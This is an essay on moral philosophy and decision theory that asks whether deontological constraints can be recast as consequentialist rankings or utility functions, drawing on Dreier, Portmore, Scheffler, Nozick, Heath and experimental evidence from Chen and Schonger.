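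He supports this with a theory Nozick considered, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must not sacrifice humans for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can weigh one creature's gain against another's loss. The constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and it is based instead on people's rationality and separateness. So someone who holds this theory has good reason to call happiness, but not the constraint, "goodness".

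Combining the two in a single number loses a distinction between kinds of wrong act. Suppose Abe's penalty for a broken promise is 30. Breaking a promise to raise welfare by 29 then scores −1, and so does a careless act that breaks no promise and lowers welfare by 1. If an act scoring 0 was available in each case, both acts fall short by 1. But breaking the promise leaves people 29 better off, and Dora would call it wrong despite its better outcome. S. A. Schroeder calls such acts "better-but-wrong". One of his examples is a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. He thinks these acts may deserve separate treatment in theories of punishment and forgiveness.

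We could recover the distinction by recording welfare and the penalty separately, but then we would be treating goodness as only one of the things that determine what Abe should do. Dreier could insist that ethics consists of verdicts and has no further structure. As Schroeder says, this strong claim would need a long argument, which Dreier doesn't give.

In a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, what one ought to do also differs from what would have the best outcome. Suppose you can raise either arm, both or neither, with the following results.

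| | Raise your right arm | Don't raise your right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your left arm | Wonderful | Dreadful |
| Don't raise your left arm | OK | OK |

Suppose you could raise both arms, but you know that if you raise your left, you will not raise your right. Some philosophers say you ought not to raise your left arm, because something dreadful will happen if you do. Others say you ought to raise it, because you ought to raise both arms and can't do so without raising the left. Both sides agree about what would happen and how good it would be, so they would have nothing to disagree about if "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" expressed the same notion.

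This case weakens Dreier's reason for thinking that no two distinct theories give the same verdicts, although it is not itself an example of such theories, because these philosophers reach different verdicts. Dreier could reply that the two sides must rank the outcomes differently after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Shyam Nair's argument that this reply would uncharitably attribute a very implausible ranking to one side.

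### Explaining a verdict

Moral theories are also meant to explain why acts are right or wrong, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit are not rival explanations of why water boils. The theologian William Paley held that an act is right because it accords with God's will, and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximise happiness. His theory permits the same acts as utilitarianism. But if Paley became convinced that God is not good and wants us to torture children for fun, he would have to conclude that we should do it. A utilitarian who came to believe the same thing about God would still think the torture wrong.

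One could object that if a cruel God is possible, the two theories do not agree in every possible situation, so the example is irrelevant. Paley can answer that a cruel God is impossible. But people can still come to believe impossible things, and when they do, they should draw different conclusions depending on which theory they accept. This is a good reason to think the theories differ.

*Going Algorithmic* compares matching verdicts to what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where the same observations can fit more than one theory. On this view, Abe and Dora have rival explanations of the same verdicts, and we can't choose between them by looking for an act on which they disagree.

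E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 argued that if we think broken promises are bad, we should think so only because breaking a promise is wrong. If they are right, Abe has the explanation backwards. Defenders of consequentializing reply that Dora does, because our reasons for doing something derive from our reasons for preferring its outcome.

Christopher Howard objected in 2021 that this reply gives people the wrong sort of reason. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. It is natural to think you must not kill him because his value forbids treating him as a mere means. Howard argues that, on the consequentialist account, you must not kill him because you should prefer not to do the killing yourself, which is a self-centred reason.

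Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, tries to combine the two explanations. He says that because we owe persons respect, you ought to rank the outcome in which you treat someone as a mere means below the outcome in which you do not. On his view, this ranking makes the killing wrong, and the victim's value ultimately explains the wrongness by explaining the ranking. Portmore calls this view Kantsequentialism, and defends it by pointing to Paley, whose theory is about God's will even though he explains what God wills by God's goodness.

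A commenter on Portmore's post accepts that the view is consequentialist but says it only mimics deontology. Deontologists such as Ross think that having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it, whatever the rank of the outcome. Portmore's answer to Howard is still good, since a reason can come from the victim by way of a preference. Whether his view is substantively consequentialist depends on whether we can say what respect requires without first saying which acts are right. Either way, the view does not help Dreier, because a theory on which respect makes killing wrong through a ranking is different from one on which respect makes it wrong directly.

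### The gimmick charge

Nozick complained in 1974 that theories of this kind are gimmicks. When we use the Footian Procedure, we rank an outcome low because Dora's theory forbids the act that leads to it, so the ranking can't explain why the act is wrong. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, calls such a ranking "an explanatory fifth wheel". Dreier can accept this and reply that, if the two theories are notational variants, each is as much a gimmick as the other.

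Portmore can't concede it, because he wants a consequentialist theory that is more plausible than its rivals. He treats Abe's special responsibility for his own promises as an independent reason to prefer keeping one. He also thinks that some of our views about what people should prefer don't come from our views about what anyone should do. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and your child is in the smaller group. You may think that Sergio ought to save the larger group, but that you ought to prefer that he save the smaller one.

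Portmore therefore uses what he calls the Coherentist Procedure, adjusting our judgements about preferences and our judgements about acts until they fit together. Suppose a theory implies that it would be morally better to turn your daughter in to the police, but you think you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. You have to give up one of these judgements, and it may be the one about the act.

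This is a reasonable answer to the gimmick charge, but it gives up the Footian Procedure's guarantee that the counterpart will reproduce every verdict. A defender of consequentializing can't combine that guarantee with the other procedure's explanation.

S. A. Schroeder points out a related conflict between Portmore and Dreier, whom critics often treat as allies. Portmore thinks Dora would have a more attractive theory if she adopted a ranking of outcomes. This requires two theories to compare, but Dreier thinks there is only one.

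### Turning utilitarianism into Kantianism

A Kantian can use the same method on utilitarianism. She says an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity, and adds that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure minus pain. Her theory then permits exactly the acts that utilitarianism permits. In general, if one theory says that F makes acts right and another says that G does, we can restate the second in the terms of the first by assuming that an act is F if and only if it is G, as long as that assumption is possible.

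Hurley describes a similar method that he calls deontologizing. It takes whatever makes an outcome rank higher and treats it as a reason that makes the act better. For example, rational egoism says that a person should bring about the outcome that is best for her. The deontologized version says that she should perform the best act, which is the one she has decisive reasons to perform, and that she has decisive reasons to do what benefits her most.

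So restating Dora's theory in Abe's terms does not support consequentialism, just as the Kantian's restatement of utilitarianism does not support Kant. Dreier accepts that the method works in both directions, and prefers the consequentialist notation because he finds it more useful. But Louise's umbrella covers too much, because if matching verdicts make everyone a consequentialist, they also make everyone a Kantian.

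Someone who thinks consequentialism has an advantage must therefore find something attractive in it that other theories lack. They usually point to the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Benjamin Sachs argued in 2010 that non-consequentialists can accept this idea too. If a ranking exists on which the acts Dora permits are exactly those whose outcomes no alternative outranks, she can accept that ranking. She can then agree that it is always permissible to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, and deny only that acts are permissible because they do so.

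To avoid Sachs's objection, Portmore includes the explanation in the attractive idea. On his formulation, an act is right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome to the alternatives. Dora can't accept this without becoming a consequentialist. But this version is much easier to reject than the original idea, because accepting it means taking a side in the dispute about what explains an act's rightness or wrongness.

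Hurley suspects that the original idea attracts us because we confuse it with the claim that it is always permissible to do the best thing one can do. Dora can accept that claim, since she thinks the best thing she can do is keep her promise. Hurley admits that this connection between duty and goodness is very thin, but considers that an advantage because both sides can start from it.

### Better relative to Abe

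Abe's ranking also depends on a sense of "better" that needs explaining. Suppose again that if he keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will break theirs and the venture's gain will be lost. Suppose also that the gain would have gone to Abe. Keeping the promise then leads to more broken promises and less welfare, and is worse for Abe. If he is to rank this outcome higher, it must be "better relative to Abe" without being better overall or better for him.

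Mark Schroeder wrote in 2007, in a passage that Hurley quotes, that he understood "good" and "good for" but not "good relative to". If the phrase belongs only to philosophical theory, people can't have found it obvious, before doing any theory, that one may always bring about what is best relative to oneself.

The usual reply is that an outcome is better relative to Abe if he has more reason to desire it, or ought to prefer it. Dreier points out that I may fittingly prefer my children's safety to your children's, while you fittingly prefer the reverse. This makes the notion intelligible. But parents' love for their children explains their preferences without any appeal to what they ought to do. If Abe prefers one kept promise of his own to two kept by others, that preference needs a similar explanation. Otherwise the ranking of outcomes will again depend on the verdict about what he ought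 to do. The best candidate is his special responsibility for his own acts.

S. A. Schroeder notes that Dreier needs less from this reply than Portmore does. Dreier only needs being better relative to someone to be a kind of goodness, even an unfamiliar one, whereas Portmore has to show that it keeps the appeal of the familiar kind.

### Muñoz's argument

Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that this appeal disappears as soon as a consequentialist counts an act as bad in itself, even without relative value. His main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless you push a large man to his death in its path from a footbridge. Pushing him has the better narrow outcome, since one person dies instead of five. A consequentialist who wants to forbid pushing him must say that the killing itself makes the broad outcome worse.

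Muñoz thinks it seems compelling that one may always bring about the best outcome because we regard acting as simply producing outcomes, so that only an outcome could count for or against an act. He contrasts this with belief, which is supposed to fit the facts. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the offer doesn't give you a reason to believe it, although it may give you a reason to get yourself hypnotised. If some acts are also responses to facts, as keeping a promise is a response to having made it, then such facts could make an act wrong even when its outcome is best.

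But if acting is only producing outcomes, two acts with the same effects can't differ in themselves. Muñoz imagines a supervillain who can make people disappear without lifting a finger. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and he saves them by making a sixth person disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, he can save either the five or the sixth, and he saves the five. In both cases the five survive and the sixth disappears, so if killing the sixth person is worse than letting him die, something other than the effects must make it worse.

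The consequentialist may reply that the broad outcome of a killing includes the fact that someone has killed. *Going Algorithmic* quotes Dreier making a similar point about lying, that my having told a lie is a consequence of my lying, though not a causal one. Muñoz answers that the outcome includes a killing only because the act was already a killing. If acting is only producing outcomes, nothing is left to explain what made the act a killing.

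If Abe made a promise to someone who has since died, and nobody else knows about it, he can count breaking it as bad only because he made it in the past. Muñoz would say that Abe is responding to a fact about his situation, as Dora does, and can't dismiss her reasons as the wrong kind.

The argument depends on Muñoz's account of why consequentialism is attractive, and someone might be drawn to consequentialism for a different reason. He also aims the argument only at people who consequentialize in order to keep that attraction. Formal consequentialism is unaffected, because we can represent Abe's choices with a utility function without claiming that consequentialism is compelling. But if Muñoz is right, the penalty that makes Abe's verdicts agree with Dora's also removes a main reason for preferring his theory to hers.

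### Separating verdicts from reasons

We need a way to describe a theory that records more than its verdicts. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. They use this method to formalise several distinctions, including the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. They also point out what they call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". In a simple example, the property that matters is "accords with God's will" for Paley and "maximises happiness" for the utilitarian.

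Schwarz explains that Dietrich and List divide each alternative into an option and a context, and that all alternatives in a situation share the same context. Some properties are intrinsic to the option, such as whether a drink contains caffeine. Others also depend on the context. For example, taking the same biscuit may be polite on one occasion and rude on another.

In these terms, we can call a theory consequentialist if the only properties that matter in it are intrinsic to the options, and non-consequentialist if properties that depend on the context also matter. Suppose Abe's options are to work on the venture or to help his friend, each with its effects on welfare. His promise to help is part of the context, because he has made it whichever option he takes. Raising expected welfare by 10 is then intrinsic to the option of working on the venture, but breaking a promise is not, because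 the same work would break no promise if he had made none. Both properties matter in Abe's theory, so by this test it is not consequentialist, even though he maximises expected utility with a penalty of 30.

Abe could change the result by describing the option as "working on the venture in breach of a promise", which makes the breach intrinsic to the option. So the test gives a definite answer only after we have decided which features belong to the option and which to its context. This is much like deciding how to individuate outcomes.

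Whichever way we decide, the test classifies Abe and Dora alike, because breaking a promise matters equally in both their theories. If Abe can say nothing more about why he ranks a broken promise so low, Dreier may be right that he and Dora differ only in notation. But Dreier would still be wrong about Paley and the utilitarian, who base the same verdicts on different properties.

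## Can an agent maximise utility without aiming at outcomes?

We can write a utility function for Dora, who keeps her promises because she owes it to people, but that does not show that her choices make sense. Suppose she could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of her own, and nothing else of moral importance depends on her choice. She refuses, although she agrees that breaking promises is wrong and that fewer broken promises would be better. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) asks how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when its only morally relevant effect would be to reduce the number of such acts.

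He traces the puzzle to a principle he calls maximising rationality. If someone accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of her two options is certain to achieve it better than the other, then, other things being equal, it is rational for her to choose that option. We rely on this principle whenever we take the quicker of two routes, so one need not be a consequentialist to find it compelling. An egoist relies on it too, with her own advantage as the goal.

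Scheffler argues that Foot's doubts about the phrase "the best outcome" do not remove the puzzle, because we can state it without any such phrase. We need only say that fewer promises will be broken if Dora breaks hers, and that it is morally preferable for nobody to break any. He adds that if Foot were right, it would be hard to explain why consequentialism troubles people who reject it.

### Can a constraint be a goal?

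One reply is that Dora's goal is only not to break promises herself, so none of her goals is frustrated when Bert and Carl break theirs. An egoist can say something like this, since she never claimed that other people's advantage was desirable. Scheffler thinks a deontologist can't. If it didn't matter morally whether people broke their promises, it would be hard to see why Dora should keep hers when breaking them suited her.

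Another reply is that she has both goals and gives priority to one of them. We represented Abe this way when he subtracted 5 for each promise that someone else breaks and 30 for each that he breaks himself. Rational people often give up some of one goal to get more of another. But Scheffler doubts that these two goals are independent. Part of the reason Abe ought not to break promises is that broken promises are objectionable, and this makes his personal goal look like a means to the general one. If so, it makes no sense to pursue the personal goal when doing so sets back the general one.

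We therefore need a reason beyond the badness of broken promises to defend the figure of 30. Abe's special responsibility for his own acts might be that reason, but we would still have to explain why it requires him to avoid breaches rather than prevent as many as he can. Scheffler does not see how to supply the missing reason, but he does not claim that it is impossible.

He also leaves open a different defence, that rationality involves more than maximising. Its defenders would have to do more than point out that constraints seem natural, because the principle that makes constraints look irrational also seems natural.

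### Nida-Rümelin's thief

Nida-Rümelin agrees that rationality involves more than pursuing goals, but he rejects a separate kind of rationality for morality. Kant distinguished moral imperatives from pragmatic ones, and Jürgen Habermas distinguishes communicative from strategic action. On views like these, decision theory covers prudence and morality limits it from outside. Nida-Rümelin objects that it is unconvincing to tell someone, "You should do x, but it is irrational to do x!" He holds that an action with the best reasons in its favour cannot be irrational, whether those reasons come from principles, obligations, institutions or self-interest.

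He therefore has to answer what he considers the strongest argument for consequentialism. According to this argument, anyone whose preferences meet the axioms of the representation theorem maximises expected utility and must therefore be a consequentialist. He calls preferences that meet these axioms "Ramsey-coherent".

His counterexample is the woman from the first section who won't steal. Suppose stealing is the only way to reach the result she likes best, and she ranks the theft below both honest acts.

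| Act | Certain result | Rank of the result | Rank of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, a theft | x | 1st | 3rd |
| v | y | 2nd | 1st |
| w | z | 3rd | 2nd |

(One sentence of the printed text swaps the letters for acts and states, but the surrounding sentences make the case clear.)

Each ranking is complete and transitive, so each has a utility function. We could give the results x, y and z utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the acts u, v and w utilities of 1, 3 and 2. But a theory that identifies each act with its consequences must give u the same utility as x. That utility would have to be the highest of the three to fit the ranking of results and the lowest to fit the ranking of acts.

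According to the abstract in ProtoSociology's *Compositionality, Concepts and Representations I* (2005), his solution is a "comprehensive description of action". We describe u as stealing something and thereby reaching x, and give that whole description a value. The woman can then maximise subjective value by doing v.

Even Jeffrey's theory, which lets her value acts directly, requires a fuller description of x. If x can come about only through the theft, "x is the case" and "I do u" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so Jeffrey's formula gives them the same desirability. Her preference for x over y must therefore be about x as it would be if she got it honestly. Once we distinguish that from x obtained by theft, she can rank y between them.

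This looks like the redescription that consequentializers use, and it can produce the same numbers, but Nida-Rümelin interprets those numbers differently. He takes them to show that the woman's preferences are coherent, and he thinks her reason for doing v is the commandment.

### Utility as a summary and as an aim

The claim that Abe maximises utility can be understood in two ways. It can mean that his preferences fit together well enough for some utility function to represent them, in which case the function is a summary of those preferences. It can also mean that Abe tries to increase a quantity called utility, as an investor tries to increase her wealth, and that he keeps his promise because doing so yields more of it.

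Suppose someone offers Abe a drug that would stop him caring about promises. If he is trying to satisfy as many of his preferences as possible, he has a reason to take it, because he could then collect every gain without losing the 30. If his utility function only summarises what he prefers now, every promise he would break after taking the drug lowers the utility of taking it. He might also refuse the drug because he is trying to increase the number of promises he keeps. But he would then regard each kept promise as something to produce, which is not how Dora thinks of hers.

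Nida-Rümelin needs the first reading, which treats the claim that rational action maximises subjective value as a summary. The claim is then compatible with the woman acting on a rule. If subjective value were instead a quantity that every rational agent tried to increase, he would find it hard to deny that rationality is consequentialist.

One can rightly object that "maximises" now means only "is consistent". Nida-Rümelin more or less accepts this when he says that the teleological intuition survives only in "a weaker coherentist form". But it also means that he has not answered Scheffler's question. The woman can consistently rank her own theft below two thefts by other people, or above them, and consistency gives her no reason to choose either ranking.

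If we limit how finely we may describe acts, the weaker claim still rules out some preferences, including cyclical ones and those of some deontologists. An absolutist who accepts no risk of a breach for any gain violates Continuity, so her preferences are not Ramsey-coherent, and Tenenbaum rejects Continuity even for more moderate views. Nida-Rümelin allows that theft might be justified to avoid starving, so a finite penalty for stealing is plausible in his case. His thesis that rational deontologists maximise subjective value therefore holds for people whose rules give way gradually as the stakes rise, but he could extend it to other deontologists only by calling them irrational.

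His defence of Completeness is also unconvincing. He argues that a deontologist can't refuse to act, so she reveals a preference about every feasible alternative, but someone who must act may simply pick an option without preferring it or being indifferent.

If the woman is not aiming at the best outcome, what else could guide her? Nida-Rümelin (1997), in *Structural Rationality and Coherentism*, approaches this question through a smoker who would be better off the sooner he gave up, even counting the pleasure of smoking. A consequentialist smoker never chooses whether to give up smoking, only whether to smoke this cigarette. If it gives him pleasure worth 1, and skipping it makes no difference to his health, smoking it has the better consequences. The same reasoning applies to the next cigarette, so his continued smoking need not show weakness of will, though we would naturally describe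 it that way.

The smoker would do better to fit his choices to a pattern, which is the idea behind Nida-Rümelin's structural rationality. The example is a good objection to judging each act by its own effects, but outcomes may still be what matters, because the pattern is attractive for the sake of the smoker's health and pleasure. The woman who won't steal is better evidence that outcomes are not what matters, since she would refuse even if honesty never made her better off.

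### Portmore's teleological conception of reasons

Portmore takes the opposite view of where reasons come from. In *The Teleological Conception of Practical Reasons*, a chapter of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, he argues that an agent's reasons for and against an act are wholly determined by her reasons for and against preferring its outcome to those of the alternatives. So if Abe has most reason to keep his promise, he has most reason to want the outcome in which he keeps it, out of all the outcomes he could bring about.

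According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore allows that someone may have more reason to desire one outcome than another, even if the other is just as good or better. Abe can therefore want the outcome in which he keeps his word without thinking it is the best one.

His argument, which he summarises in an article also called *The teleological conception of practical reasons*, starts from the idea that our actions affect how the world goes. Whenever we choose an act, we also choose which of several possible worlds will be actual, and we aim to make the world go a certain way whenever we act intentionally. He thinks it natural to conclude that what we have most reason to do depends on which of the available worlds we have most reason to want.

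The first step is true if we describe outcomes broadly, since the world in which Abe keeps his promise differs from the world in which he breaks it. But this shows only that choices among acts correspond to choices among worlds. Dora can agree and say that she should want the world in which she keeps her promise because she ought to keep the promise. Portmore therefore relies heavily on the claim about what we aim at when we act.

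### Hurley on the standard story of action

Hurley (2017), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, argues that this claim comes from a theory of action that most philosophers treat as neutral between moral views. The theory, which Donald Davidson and Carl Hempel developed in the 1960s, distinguishes raising one's arm from the arm's merely going up. When I raise my arm, a desire and a belief of mine cause the movement and give my reason for it. Hurley finds three commitments in its usual form:

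1. Beliefs and desires are what make sense of an intentional action.
2. These beliefs and desires are attitudes that we can express with a "that" clause.
3. The object of such an attitude is the state of affairs that the clause describes.

The story works well for someone who flips a switch because she wants the room to be lit, but less well for someone who just wants to go for a walk. Under the third commitment, she wants the state of affairs in which she goes for a walk, and she walks in order to bring it about. Her reason to walk then has the same form as a reason to get somebody else to walk. If every reason is a reason to bring about a state of affairs, the natural next step is to rank states of affairs and tell people to bring about the best one.

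Hurley thinks this explains why even opponents of consequentialism find constraints puzzling. Thomas Nagel set out to defend a broadly Kantian ethics, but in 1970 he defined a reason as a reason to promote some event, and treated doing an act as a special case of promoting its occurrence. He later called constraints "formally puzzling". According to Hurley, Nagel found them puzzling because his definition made every reason not to do something a reason to reduce how often it happens.

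One can reject any of the three commitments. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects the first, denying that desires are a separate source of motivation and explaining action by intentions, whose objects are acts. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe reject the second. They point out that one act often makes sense of another. For example, I am breaking eggs because I am making pancakes, and making them is what I want to do.

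Hurley himself suggests a smaller change, which keeps the first two commitments and drops the third. He borrows a distinction from Talbot Brewer. On the strong view, every desire is a desire that some proposition be true. On the weak view, we can state every desire as a proposition, but only in the sense that the desire is satisfied if and only if the proposition is true. If Abe wants to keep his promise and succeeds, it will be true that he keeps it, but it does not follow that he kept it in order to make this true.

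The distinction affects what counts as doing what one wants. If Abe wanted only that he keep his promise, he would have as much reason to arrange for a hypnotist to make him keep it as to keep it himself. Most people who want to keep their word do not think of their own conduct this way.

A defender of Portmore could reply that the outcome in which Abe acts under hypnosis differs from the one in which he acts freely, and that Abe has more reason to want the second. This reply handles the case by counting more of the act's character as part of the outcome, but it does not show that Abe's reason to prefer the free act comes before his reason to perform it. Hurley's argument does not settle the matter either, because it removes a reason for thinking that Portmore must be right without showing that he is wrong.

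Hurley extends the criticism to rational choice theory, which he says contains all three commitments. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, a book draft, he takes up Elizabeth Anderson's example of voting. Suppose voting inconveniences a woman by 1 unit of utility, her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, and the better result would be worth a million units. Voting has an expected utility of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so she should stay at home. Pointing out that everyone gains from a working democracy doesn't change this, because it will work just as well without her.

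These figures count against voting because they include only its effects. If she also assigns a utility of 2 to doing her share, voting scores 1.1 and she should vote. Hurley would then object that she votes because she has a duty to, not to produce an event worth 2. His objection is fair if the 2 is meant to describe her aim, but not if it only summarises how strongly she wants to vote. The second reading fits the weak view well, since a utility function can rank the proposition "I vote" without making its truth her purpose. Hurley's criticism therefore does not refute Nida-Rümelin's version of utility theory.

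### Nozick's symbolic utility

Some philosophers have preferred to change the formula, so that the value of doing something appears beside the value of its results. Robert Nozick, who had defended side constraints in 1974, lectured on principles and decisions in 1991 under the title *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, and two years later published *The Nature of Rationality*. There, according to the publisher's description, Nozick brings the symbolic meaning of actions into decision theory and proposes that a rational agent maximises "decision-value". We can write the decision value of an act A as

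DV(A) = W_c · CEU(A) + W_e · EEU(A) + W_s · SU(A).

CEU is the act's causal expected utility, which counts only what the act would bring about. EEU is its evidential expected utility, which, like Jeffrey's formula, treats the act as evidence about the world. SU is its symbolic utility, and each W is a weight. *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, explains that Nozick combined the causal and evidential theories because he thought we could not be fully confident in either. *Nozick's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, describes symbolic utility as the utility that comes from performing the act.

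The twins' prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of Jeffrey shows how the terms combine. Cooperating scores 1 less than defecting on the causal calculation, and 2.7 − 1.3 = 1.4 more on the evidential one. Let the causal, evidential and symbolic weights be 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that cooperating has a symbolic utility of s because it expresses solidarity, while defecting has none. Cooperating then leads by

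3 × (−1) + 2 × 1.4 + s = s − 0.2.

A twin should cooperate if expressing solidarity is worth more than 0.2 to her, even if she knows that cooperating won't affect her sister's choice.

Symbolic utility could also help the smoker. Skipping one cigarette does nothing for his health, but it can stand for giving up, and Nozick applies the idea to impulse control, among other subjects. Symbolic utility could help someone who disagrees with Abe about risk, too. If Abe's train has a 30% chance of breaking down, the fixed penalty makes going worth 10 − 9 = 1. Suppose that going would also express carelessness towards his friend, and that this has a symbolic utility of −2. With equal weights on the penalty and the symbol, going scores −1 and he should stay at home. The negative symbolic utility does not have to shrink in proportion to the risk.

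This departs less from expected utility than it appears to. At least in these examples, an act has the same symbolic meaning whatever results from it, so we can add its symbolic utility to the utility of each outcome. In the twins' case, adding s/5 to both outcomes of cooperating has the same effect as the separate term, because the causal and evidential weights sum to 5. But the separate term shows which part of the total comes from the act and which from its results.

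Symbolism might supply the reason that Scheffler was looking for. If Dora breaks her promise to a friend, she herself expresses disregard for that friend, and preventing two breaches by other people does not cancel this. Nozick, as quoted in an old Wikipedia article, calls being ethical one of the most effective ways to symbolise a connection to what we value most. But Dora would say that she owes it to her friend to keep the promise, whether or not keeping it expresses anything. If she kept it for what that expressed, she would be open to the charge of self-centredness that Howard brought against relative rankings.

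### Heath's norms

In *Following the Rules*, first published in 2008, Heath (2011) gives rules a place in rational choice without asking what they symbolise. He starts from laboratory games. According to the publisher's description, these have shown that people do not constantly recalculate to maximise their utility, and the usual response has been to treat their rule-following as some sort of mistake. Heath argues that following rules, including those of etiquette and good reasoning as well as morality, is an essential part of rational action.

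A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how the model works. People have a "normative control system", which Heath represents as a higher-order preference. It gives a certain weight to reasons that come from social norms, and this weight can exceed that of ordinary preferences, such as a preference for apples over oranges. Part of the motivation is that standard theory often leaves it indeterminate what utility maximisers will do in social situations. A simple way to write the model is

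V(A) = k · N(A) + Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where N(A) measures how well the act conforms to the norms and k is the weight that the agent gives them.

Let N be −1 for breaking a promise and 0 for keeping it. If Abe's k is 30, breaking his promise for an expected gain of 10 scores 10 − 30 = −20, as it did with a penalty. But the formula separates what the norm requires (N) from how much weight the agent gives to norms (k), while a penalty combines them in one number. Suppose Bert accepts the same norm but has a k of only 5. He scores the same breach at 10 − 5 = 5, and commits it. Abe and Bert agree about what the norm requires and how good the results would be, but differ in how much weight they give to norms.

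For Nozick, the same breach matters because of what it expresses, so an act that breaks a rule but expresses nothing has no symbolic cost. In Heath's model, the norm itself counts against the act. This is closer to how Dora thinks, and it takes up Scheffler's suggestion that rationality might include more than maximising. The difficulty is how much weight the norm should get. Metapsychology's review of an earlier book of Heath's, *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, reports his view that successful socialisation leads people to give normative reasons priority over strategic ones. This explains how Abe came to have a k of 30, but it doesn't settle whether Bert, who was brought up differently, is making a mistake.

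Nida-Rümelin rejects all models of this type. According to the description of his 2019 book *Structural Rationality and Other Essays on Practical Reason*, neither social preferences nor meta-preferences can adequately account for the variety of reasons on which people act. Someone who does what her social role requires, for example, is not irrational just because we can find nothing she is maximising. The objection is strong if Heath's k is supposed to be a quantity that people consult when they decide. If k only summarises how far someone will go to follow a norm, it plays the same role as the subjective value that Nida-Rümelin himself says every rational agent maximises, and he has no reason to object to it.

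## Can choices reveal whether people value acts or results?

Heath's k and Abe's penalty both represent how much weight someone puts on an act itself. Economists have tried to find out whether real people put any weight on acts. A single choice rarely shows this, because someone who gives money to a charity may value the giving or what the charity will do with the money. These motives can lead to different choices when her decision might have no effect.

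Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, base a test on this idea. A participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to a charity, writes down her decision and seals it in an envelope. She knows the probability that it will take effect, and a wheel spin determines whether it does. If it does, the experimenters open the envelope and carry out her decision. If it doesn't, they shred the envelope unopened, and she and the charity get amounts the experimenters set beforehand. Nobody else learns what a shredded envelope contained, so the decision can't affect the charity, her reputation or the experimenters' data.

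### What the test predicts

Suppose first that the participant cares only about who ends up with how much money. Let p be the probability that her decision takes effect, u(d) the utility of the result if she gives d, and u(n) the utility of the preset result. Giving d then has an expected utility of

p · u(d) + (1 − p) · u(n).

The second term is the same whatever she decides, so the gift with the highest u(d) is best at every probability above zero. Lowering p reduces a gift's expected cost and expected benefit in the same proportion.

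Chen and Schonger prove this without assuming that she maximises expected utility. They assume only first-order stochastic dominance, which means that improving one possible result of a gamble, without changing the probabilities, never makes the gamble worse. If she would rather give 5 than nothing, she must also prefer a 10% chance of giving 5 to a 10% chance of giving nothing, when the remaining 90% leads to the same preset result in both gambles. The weaker assumption is useful because many people violate Independence, which might otherwise explain any change in their choices.

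Now suppose she puts duty first. Chen and Schonger model such a person with a lexical ranking, like the pairs of numbers we used for absolute constraints. She rules out every gift that falls short of her duty, then chooses among the rest by their results. If she thinks she must give at least a fifth, she might give exactly a fifth. The probability affects neither what her duty permits nor which permitted result she likes best, so she too makes the same choice whatever the probability.

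Someone who weighs the act against its results can behave differently. Suppose that, if her decision takes effect, keeping the money is worth 10 to her and giving it away is worth 0, but the act of choosing to give is worth 4 in itself. She gets the 4 for choosing to give even if the experimenters shred her envelope, so it does not depend on p. If we set the utility of the preset result at 0, her options have the following expected utilities.

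| Probability that the decision takes effect | Choose to keep | Choose to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

She gives when 10p is less than 4, which means when the probability p is below 0.4. Without the 4, she would keep the money at every probability, and if she cared only about the 4, she would always give.

When people can give any amount, the change may be gradual. Let b(d) be the value of choosing to give d, and suppose each further franc adds less to b than the last. Each franc costs her p in expectation, so she gives until the next one would add less than p. She therefore gives more when p is lower.

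A change in her choices as the probability changes is therefore evidence of a mixed motive, but choosing the same way at every probability is not evidence that her motive is pure. If choosing to give were worth 12 to the person in the table, she would give at every probability even though she cares about the money. The direction of the change depends on how the two values combine. Chen and Schonger show that if the value of the act depends strongly on how much money she has left, she may give less as the probability falls.

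### The two experiments

Chen and Schonger ran the envelope experiment in Zurich. Most participants had 20 Swiss francs, which they could share with Doctors Without Borders, and their decision had either a 15-in-16 or a 3-in-16 chance of taking effect. Participants gave an average of 25% of the money when the probability was high and 38% when it was low.

This is a large shift, but the evidence for it is weak. Shredding destroyed most of the 264 participants' decisions, leaving 71 to analyse. In a regression, the effect is significant only at the 10% level, so a difference this large would not be very surprising if the probability had no effect.

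The second experiment took place on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each of 902 workers could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross, and each decision had a 100%, 66%, 33%, 5% or 1% chance of taking effect. On average, workers gave 18% of the bonus (9 cents) when their decision was certain to count and 27% (13.5 cents) when it had a 1% chance. The effect is significant at the 5% level in a simple regression, but the probability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gifts.

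The experimenters could see every decision in the online version. Chen and Schonger suggest that strong motives to do with the experimenter would make the shift smaller. However, a moderate wish to look generous would produce a shift by itself. If impressing the experimenter is worth 4 to a worker who does not value the act, she will switch at 0.4, just like the person in the table. The Zurich experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters see only decisions that take effect, so the chance to impress them falls with the probability that the decision takes effect.

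### Fair chances and the effort of thinking

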